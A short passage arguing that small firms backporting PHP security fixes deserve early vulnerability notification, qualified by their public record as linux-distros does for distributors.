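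Small repair firms have a stronger complaint than small operators, because they compete with the large companies that would hear about vulnerabilities first. Two people who backport PHP fixes for local hosting companies could lose their customers if they always started two weeks after their larger competitors. A programme can judge small firms by their public record, as linux-distros does with distributors. New firms would have to build a record first, but a small firm could qualify without paying for certificates or hiring a compliance department.
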